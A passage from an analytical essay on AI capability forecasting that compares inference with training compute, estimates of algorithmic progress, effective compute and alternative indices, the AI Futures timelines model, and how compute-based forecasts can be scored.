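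He measured the exchange rate at a GPQA Diamond score of 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach it, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post gives this gap as 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 OOMs, so the 1.4 may come from confusing the factor with its logarithm. The corrected figure still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it comes from one score on one benchmark. On the test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens than models in the next band of training compute.

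#### From tokens to FLOP

Fourteen times the tokens doesn't mean fourteen times the compute, because a model with less training is usually smaller and costs less per token. If both models follow the compute-optimal rule, the one with 10 times less training costs 1/√10, or about a third, as much per token. The difference in inference compute is then:

14.4 / √10 ≈ 4.5 times, or about 0.66 OOMs

The calculation assumes that both developers sized their models by the same rule. Many developers now make models smaller than the rule advises, which affects the result if inference compute per token no longer follows training compute, but not if they all shrink their models by the same proportion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 9 times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, but only 5.1 billion active parameters against 3.6 billion, so it uses about 1.4 times as much compute per token. If the smaller of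 these two models generated 14 times as many tokens as the larger, it would use about 10 times as much compute. The calculation also ignores the extra compute that long contexts require, which would raise the smaller model's total.

A forecaster should use the token figure to estimate how much longer a particular model has to run to match one with more training. The FLOP figure is more useful for estimating how many chips each option needs.

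### The exchange rate varies by task

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison than models from different companies, because OpenAI released them on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher on every benchmark at any number of tokens. He also measured how much each model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens between low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests models on customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

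He concluded from this that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. The SciCode result seems to suggest the opposite. If a model with less training gains little from extra thinking on hard problems, a developer can't easily make up for the missing training by letting it think longer. On tasks like these, training and inference look more like complements, since more training makes each extra token more useful. The evidence is thin, though, because each slope is based on only two points.

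In a controlled experiment, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025, *Scale or Reason?*) had one large model answer the same questions twice, with and without a written chain of reasoning. They trained small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks. At equal size, models trained on the reasoning usually did better. On open-ended mathematics questions, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4%, while a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly scored 53.6%.

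At equal compute, the reasoning models' advantage mostly disappeared. They wrote about 7 to 15 times as many tokens, and for most tasks a larger model answering directly was as accurate with less compute. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended questions and for models with at least 7 billion parameters. On one multiple-choice programming test, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model used 10 times as much inference compute as a 7-billion-parameter model that did about as well without reasoning.

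Boizard and colleagues seem to count only the compute for fine-tuning, which favours the larger models because their pretraining also used more compute. The inference comparison doesn't have this problem. They also found that reasoning was 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. Small models get more questions wrong, which partly explains their higher average token counts.

### How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer thinking

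Comparing a reasoning model with its base model shows the combined effect of RL and longer answers. Epoch AI researchers had estimated that about half the gain came from each. In October 2025, Ord tried to measure the split more exactly using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with different amounts of thinking.

Ord plotted the model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and read off the score at the number of tokens the base model used. He credited the difference between that score and the base model's own to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

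| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the gain from longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens. Measuring at equal length matters because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about twice as much text as the base model even with thinking turned off. Comparing the two without matching length would credit RL with some of the effect of the extra text.

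The split assumes that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If Anthropic had improved the base model in between, that improvement would account for part of the gain at equal length, and RL's share would be even smaller. The line is also less reliable for scores near 0% or 100%, though Ord found that longer thinking still had the larger share when using curves that flatten at the ends.

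The 82% is the share of the improvement that requires extra inference compute on every question, and that would disappear if users limited the model to short answers. It doesn't mean that the base model could have achieved 82% of the improvement just by writing 30 times as much, because RL taught the model to make use of the longer answers.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast benchmark scores improved over time, with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost, so roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending on inference. That is close to the 63% that Ord attributed to longer thinking. On mock AIME problems, however, spending explained much less of the progress, while Ord attributed 92% to longer thinking.

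The two studies measured different things, which may explain the gap. Ord compared one model with its base model and counted tokens. Gundlach and colleagues compared many models from April 2024 to November 2025, when token prices were falling, and counted dollars. They also suggest that RL improved AIME scores without directly raising inference costs. Forecasters can better judge a particular new model with Ord's split, and a trend over several years with the price regression.

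### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The inference cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls over time, by roughly 5 to 10 times a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only a factor of 3 in eight months, which is about 5 times a year.

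The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen for several reasons. Better training and distillation let smaller models match earlier, larger ones. Models can also learn to reason more concisely, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and new chips perform more FLOP per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance on GPQA Diamond and AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

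Other estimates are much higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it measured the price per token, and newer models often write more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla did count tokens and found that the cost of running a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. But his weighted average was 32,000 with all the data and 27 without one capability level, which the very expensive o1 had distorted. The estimate of 5 to 10 looks more trustworthy, since two groups reached it independently and neither result depended so much on a single model.

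This average covers very different cases. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly.

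Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because those models were larger and wrote longer answers. So new capabilities tend to appear at a high price, which then falls quickly. If research like the HAWK attack became cheaper at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a similar result would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in mid-2027 and $1,000 to $4,000 in mid-2028. Nobody has measured the trend for one-off research, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that a forecast could be off by two years because the forecaster didn't specify whether the date was for when a model could first do something or when doing it became cheap.

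### When inference produces training data

Extra inference compute used on one answer improves only that answer, and the developer or user has to pay for it again on the next task. A developer can also use inference compute internally to create training data, so that later models keep some of the improvement. Cotra listed this method, called iterated distillation and amplification, in 2020. Ord describes it as a loop in which each new model learns to give directly the answers that the previous model needed a lot of inference compute to reach.

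DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of the loop working. It learned Go by playing against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve on the model's immediate choices. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved model then guided the search in later games. Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol.

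After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero levelled off at a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play at a professional level without search, and search added more than 2,100 points.

For language models, the equivalent would be to have a model reason at length about many problems, keep the best answers, and train the next model to produce them with little or no reasoning. Mathematics and programming suit this best, because a program can check which answers are right. Ord argues that such data could also help with a shortage of good training text. The web has about 30 times as much text as GPT-4 trained on, but most of it is lower quality.

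Ord doubts that the loop will work as well as it did in Go. The gains might level off early, or each new model might have to be larger than the last. In October 2025 he wrote that no laboratory had been seen to use it successfully for language models. In 2026 Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions for it in place, with smaller models and rapidly falling inference costs, but couldn't tell from public data whether any company was doing it. Parts of the process are already common, since DeepSeek and others train models on reasoning that stronger models wrote.

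If the loop works, it will use a lot of compute, nearly all of it for inference. Suppose a model with N active parameters makes 100 attempts at each problem, and a developer trains a new model of the same size on the best attempt. Generating the attempts takes 100 × 2N = 200N FLOP per token kept, and training on that token takes 6N. Generating the data therefore takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it. Epoch AI's rule for total training compute excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so it would count only the 6N. In Epoch's database, the new model would look far more capable than expected for its training compute, and an observer could wrongly credit better algorithms.

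## Effective compute and other ways to restate the index

A model trained on data that an earlier model generated looks unusually capable for its own training compute, and so does a model that learned to reason through a small amount of RL. Forecasters can keep a FLOP scale despite such gaps by converting every improvement into extra training compute. This is the effective compute of Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts:

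effective compute = efficiency gain × physical training compute

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability since a base year.

The growth rates of the two factors multiply. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch AI's figures as 3.6 times a year for physical compute and 3.0 times for algorithms, which together make about 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. Davidson and Houlden use a similar rate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so they treat one order of magnitude of effective compute as about a year of progress.

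### The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning

About a year after o1 came out, Epoch AI researchers estimated how much extra pretraining its new abilities were worth. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and they calculated it as follows:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid, or S-curve, of score against pretraining compute.
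3. Choose a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
4. Read off the curve how much pretraining compute would give the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide that amount by the training compute of the counterpart.

On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in effective compute. OpenAI probably trained o1 with less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o, so nearly all of that increase counts as better algorithms.

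The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. As in Ord's calculation, each OOM multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor, m. If o1 scores about 77% and GPT-4o about 48%, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.6. A ninefold gain then implies that m is a little under 4. If m were 3, the gain would be 15-fold, and if it were 6, about fivefold. This calculation ignores the 25% that a model can score on GPQA by guessing. The only evidence for the slope comes from a few GPT models.

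Epoch AI also points out a likely bias. OpenAI improved its pretraining algorithms from one GPT model to the next, so the fitted curve reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. That makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small.

The researchers tried the same calculation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model, the pairing Ord later used. Across both families and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and a mock AIME), the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They couldn't extend the method much further because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve and nobody had compute estimates for Gemini.

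Their biggest caveat is that these gains include the effect of longer thinking. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, and larger token budgets tended to give larger gains. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 therefore applies to a model only at a particular token budget.

The gain also varies by task. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond. When the researchers compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks, about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. One explanation is that mathematics is easier to train on because developers can check the answers automatically. But reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, a test with no single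 right answer, so this explanation is incomplete. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, so reasoning may well give no gain on more than a tenth of real work.

A factor of 10 is large for a single innovation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies often find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and only occasionally 10. Epoch AI thought reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That seems doubtful at the scale of current models, because Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times for large training runs, and its advantage grows with compute.

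### What a one-off factor of ten is worth

At 3 times a year, algorithms take about 2.1 years to improve tenfold, while effective compute, growing 10.7 times a year, takes just under one year to grow tenfold. The 2.1 years measures how much ordinary algorithmic research the arrival of reasoning models was worth. The one-year figure applies when moving a forecast date, because physical compute would have kept growing in the meantime. If a forecast had effective compute reaching a threshold in January 2030, an unexpected tenfold gain would bring the date forward to about January 2029. A 100-fold gain, the top of Epoch AI's range, would bring it forward by almost two years.

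This shift happens once and doesn't change the growth rate afterwards, unless further RL keeps adding to the gain. It is also small next to the uncertainty in some forecasts. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by about seven OOMs, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the change in 2024 was probably too small to matter on that scale. The shift matters more for Davidson's forecast, because his best guess put only four OOMs between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them.

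It's hard to say how a tenfold increase in effective compute changes the work a model can do. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that each tenfold increase could improve a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human professional ability and also allow three times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast. An improvement of one standard deviation would take a median member of a profession to the 84th percentile.

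Part of the evidence for this is that o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and on AIME. But the tenfold increase in training compute between o1 and o3 was in RL compute, which started as a small part of the total. Treating it as one OOM of effective compute assumes the exchange rate that the comparison is supposed to support. The comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams gives a similar figure and doesn't have this problem.

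### Whether a forecast in effective compute can fail

Effective compute has a logical weakness as an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates capability to compute with this equation:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. F is physical training compute, k is the number of points each OOM adds, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. If b₀ is the quality in the base year, effective compute is:

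log F_eff = log F + (b − b₀) / k

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

log F_eff = (C − b₀) / k

Physical compute drops out of this calculation, so the resulting effective compute is the capability score in different units. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that effective compute "requires an underlying capability metric to define".

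A forecast stated in effective FLOP can be made to fit any result if the forecaster infers algorithmic efficiency from that result. Suppose a forecaster says that 10^30 effective FLOP will be enough to train an AI that can do a software engineer's job. If a developer trains such an AI with 10^27 physical FLOP, the forecaster can conclude that algorithms have become 1,000 times as efficient and that the forecast was right. If a run of 10^30 physical FLOP doesn't produce such an AI, the forecaster can conclude that the developer's algorithms were inefficient.

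The forecast has content if the efficiency gain is estimated from something other than the capability being forecast. For example, a forecaster could measure the gain on some benchmarks and use it to predict results on others. If reasoning had given a tenfold gain on every benchmark, measuring it on GPQA would have been enough to predict results in law or biology. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 shows that this method works badly for reasoning models. A forecaster who took the gain from the wrong benchmark could be off by one or two OOMs, which is one or two years of growth at the recent rate. An average over many benchmarks, such as ECI, only hides this variation.

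The other way is to predict the gain in advance. Cotra and Davidson both chose rates of algorithmic progress when they made their forecasts, and those rates could turn out wrong. Defenders of effective compute can fairly reply that forecasters don't need to know which innovation will come next if the total gain has grown steadily. On this view, reasoning models are part of the trend, like the Transformer before them. The strength of this reply depends on how well anyone can measure the trend.

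### How fast algorithms improve

The estimates differ widely. The most familiar comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the rate at about 6 times a year by its main method and 10 times by comparing models directly.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher took thirteen score levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the fall in compute over time. The average across levels, using subjective weights, was a 57-fold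 fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, best guess | Catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2–200× |
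| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | All training, including RL | 10× | 2–50× |

A tenfold gain from reasoning equals about two years of progress at a growth rate of 3 times a year, but less than seven months at 60 times a year.

Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers reach an existing capability with less compute. Those developers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. The relevant rate for forecasting when a capability first appears is progress at the frontier, which nobody can observe directly. Measuring it would require knowing how good a model trained with, say, 2020 methods and today's compute would be.

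Distillation increases the efficiency gain for existing capabilities but doesn't advance the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, a developer can distil the resulting model into one that needs much less compute, but can't use distillation to train a better model with 10^25 FLOP.

Scher's rate probably also includes a good deal of inference compute, because he used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort and didn't count the tokens. One of his checks compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a reduction of about 40 times per year. But it used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risks, since the cost of running a model on a dangerous task is usually small. The AI safety researcher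 Rohin Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability but no longer is, because of reasoning models.

Shah also objected that the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the average. Scher removed both and still got a mean of 44 and a median of 16, and Shah withdrew that objection.

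#### Algorithms that depend on scale

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from increases in physical compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model, trained at various sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of this came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance of parameters and data. Developers made each change once, and its benefit grew as they scaled up.

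The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the pattern holds, the two factors in effective compute aren't independent. A forecaster who expects physical compute to grow more slowly after 2030 should then also expect slower algorithmic progress, and assuming it continues at 3 times a year would be too optimistic.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from a well-configured Transformer, have added up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also suspects that some of the higher rates involve double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their speed it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outside estimate of the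 company's compute already includes it. Byrnes puts RL and reasoning in a separate category because he thinks their effects can't sensibly be expressed as efficiency.

Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates also questions whether a rate of 10 times a year is plausible. That rate would imply a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar. The review's best explanation is a combination of scale-dependent algorithms and better training data. Its author still gives 10 times a year as a best guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The ends of that interval differ by 1.4 OOMs a year, so a forecast of effective compute three years ahead would be uncertain by more than four OOMs.

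#### A prediction that could fail

In December 2025 Scher turned his estimate into a prediction with a date. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. He predicted the smallest amount of compute that would be enough for a score of 65 by 29 September 2026, and Shah gave a rival figure:

| Forecaster | Median (FLOP) | Implied gain in a year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
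| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20× | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 13× | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

These predictions avoid the circularity because they concern physical compute and a published score, but they don't distinguish very well between the rates in dispute. Progress of 3 times a year would have given about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's, and the figure for 60 times a year is inside both. Scoring the predictions also requires the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its benchmarks over time.

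### Indices that don't need an efficiency gain

A forecaster can drop the efficiency gain and choose a quantity that somebody can measure without looking at the capability. Ord's formula, which adds 0.7 times the OOMs of inference compute to the OOMs of pretraining, is an index of this kind. In general form it is:

index = log₁₀(training compute) + w × log₁₀(inference compute relative to a standard answer)

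The formula has the advantage that both of its terms are physical amounts, so a model can reach the predicted index and still fail to show the capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute, which gives the formula some theoretical support.

The weight w is hard to estimate. Epoch AI split Claude's gain roughly evenly between reasoning training and extended thinking, which allows a rough check. If the total gain was a factor of 10, thinking contributed a factor of about 3, or half an OOM. Thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so w is between 0.4 and 0.5. That is noticeably lower than 0.7, and over 4 OOMs of inference the difference amounts to about one OOM of training. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, the best way to use inference compute also changes with the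 difficulty of the task and the ability of the model, so there may be no single value of w.

#### Total research compute

Total research compute has an advantage as an index now, because it doesn't change when a developer moves compute from pretraining to RL. It may also explain gains in algorithmic efficiency, instead of just being multiplied by them. Josephson's team sorted past innovations by whether they help at small scale, and concluded that the most valuable ones needed a lot of compute to discover and test. If so, developers with more research compute should find better algorithms.

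The disadvantage is that the total covers a whole company rather than one model, so a company that spreads its research over video, robotics and language could have a large total and a mediocre language model. Few companies publish the figure. It would not fully account for data quality either, since developers also pay people to write problems and design RL environments.

#### Spending

Spending puts all of these inputs in one unit, including human data, which costs OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars. It also gets around the difference between FLOP and chip time, because a developer pays for the chips even when an RL run leaves them half idle. But a dollar buys more each year. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train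 GPT-2 seven years earlier, in 2019. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. A forecast based on spending needs a price trend that combines all four, which brings back most of the uncertainty in the efficiency gain.

Some forecasters extrapolate revenue instead, as a sign of how useful AI has become. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Developers can't easily inflate revenue by training on benchmarks, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and it's unclear what level of revenue would correspond to a particular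 capability.

#### Task length

METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete needs no compute figure. It measures the whole system, so it counts gains from pretraining, RL and longer thinking without anyone having to decide how to convert one into another. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, and METR usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

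One drawback is that the trend doesn't explain why task length grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model predicts that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The model assumes there is no software-only acceleration, so it is probably too pessimistic if AI can greatly speed up research on its own.

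The trend has also sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 3.8 doublings, or 2.2 years at the historical rate and 1.4 years at the 2025 rate.

Task length is also becoming hard to measure for the most capable models. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest task length at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough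 to challenge the model. That range is too wide to settle a forecast about the most capable models.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, combines task length with effective compute. Its model, released in December 2025, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecasters first convert METR's trend in task length over time into a trend over effective compute. They then guess how long a task an Automated Coder must handle and find the corresponding effective compute. Finally, they simulate growth in compute, staff and AI's own contribution to research to estimate when a developer will reach that level.

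Compared with a simple trend in task length, this approach allows for progress to slow if compute growth does, or to accelerate if AI speeds up research. It also uses a measured trend instead of Cotra's comparison with the brain. But it needs a guess about the required task length, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave 2029 if each doubling of task length gets easier and 2034 if doublings stay equally hard. With equally hard doublings at the recent pace of one every four months, it gave 2030.

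Kokotajlo suspected that the recent pace wouldn't last, because developers couldn't keep scaling up RL so fast once it made up most of their training compute, as Ord had also argued. By April 2026, he had nevertheless moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways of setting the effective compute requirement: revenue, and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift because they find it easier to say what level an Automated Coder implies. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift is currently 2x, an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x, and uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Task length, uplift and revenue gave similar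 dates in the full model, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three.

The August update also replaced effective compute with ECI as the default scale on the project's website. The forecasters called the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". In the model, though, ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, matched to the current score of 161 and the current growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, each order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 14.6 points. The change makes it easier to compare the model with published scores, but the model still assumes that one number is enough to determine capability.

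In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

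To reach that date, the forecasters combined the full model with several simple extrapolations, including the speed-up that staff report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple methods mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model's median was February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They don't yet know why that speed-up was so unlikely under the model. Most of the simple extrapolations have no compute input, so a forecaster relying on them would notice a slowdown in compute only after the trends had changed.

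## Were the forecasts confirmed, refuted or neither?

To score a forecast of the form "capability X at Y FLOP", a judge has to know which of three claims the forecaster made:

- Y is enough. A developer who trains a model with Y FLOP, and has had time to learn how, will get X.
- Y is needed. Nobody will get X with less than Y.
- Y is the best estimate. X will probably arrive somewhere near Y, and the forecaster gives a range around it.

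Each claim does well or badly depending on whether developers have reached X and whether any has spent Y.

| What happened | Y is enough | Y is needed | Y is the best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X reached, Y spent | Holds, if the models trained with Y can do X | Holds, if no model with less compute could do X | Good, if X first appeared near Y |
| X reached, Y not spent | Not tested | Refuted | Too high |
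| X not reached, Y spent | Refuted | Not tested | Too low |
| X not reached, Y not spent | Not tested | Holds so far | Slight evidence that Y isn't too high |

How serious a miss is depends on the width of the forecast's range. Suppose Davidson's figure of 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation is the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Reaching full automation with 10^33 would then be an ordinary miss, because the curve gives a 16% chance that 10^33 or less is enough. Reaching it with 10^30 would be a bad miss, because the chance that 10^30 or less is enough is about 2%.

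If a capability arrives with less training compute than forecast, this refutes outright only a claim that the forecast amount was necessary, and none of the five forecasters made that claim. Cotra and Davidson gave best estimates with very wide ranges. The Direct Approach gives an upper limit, which is a claim about how much compute is sufficient, and Aschenbrenner's argument is also closest to a claim of that kind. In *AI 2027*, the capabilities hardly depend on the compute figures.

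### Large gains for little extra training compute

Reasoning models still give critics an argument that the forecasts failed:

1. The forecasters expected a large gain in capability to require a large increase in training compute.
2. Reasoning models gained a lot with a small increase. By Epoch AI's estimate, o1's gain on GPQA Diamond was worth nine times more compute, and OpenAI probably used less than 20% more.
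3. If capability can rise that much while training compute hardly changes, training compute doesn't determine capability.

On this view, nobody should trust a date that depends on the link between the two.

The argument's opening premise is weak because Cotra, Davidson and Aschenbrenner all expected better algorithms to reduce the compute a capability needs. A ninefold gain is surprising only to the extent that it exceeds what they allowed for. In Cotra's forecast, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, so even if she had allowed for none of the ninefold gain, it would bring her dates forward by only about 1.7 years.

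The last premise is stronger, because much of the gain from reasoning depends on long answers, which take compute that training totals don't include. Two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability, and so can one model at two settings. Davidson allowed for this in 2023 by assuming that inference compute could replace one to three orders of magnitude of training compute. But estimates of a model's ability based only on its training compute will now often be wrong.

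If Ord is right that cheap RL scaling is ending, this departure from the old pattern may not last. Progress hasn't obviously slowed yet, and METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic suggests it has sped up.

### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

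Cotra's forecast combined assumptions about the compute that transformative AI needs, the price of hardware, developers' spending and the rate at which algorithms improve. Researchers have since measured all of these except the first, so they can check the other three directly for errors. Scott Alexander did this for Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, drawing on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

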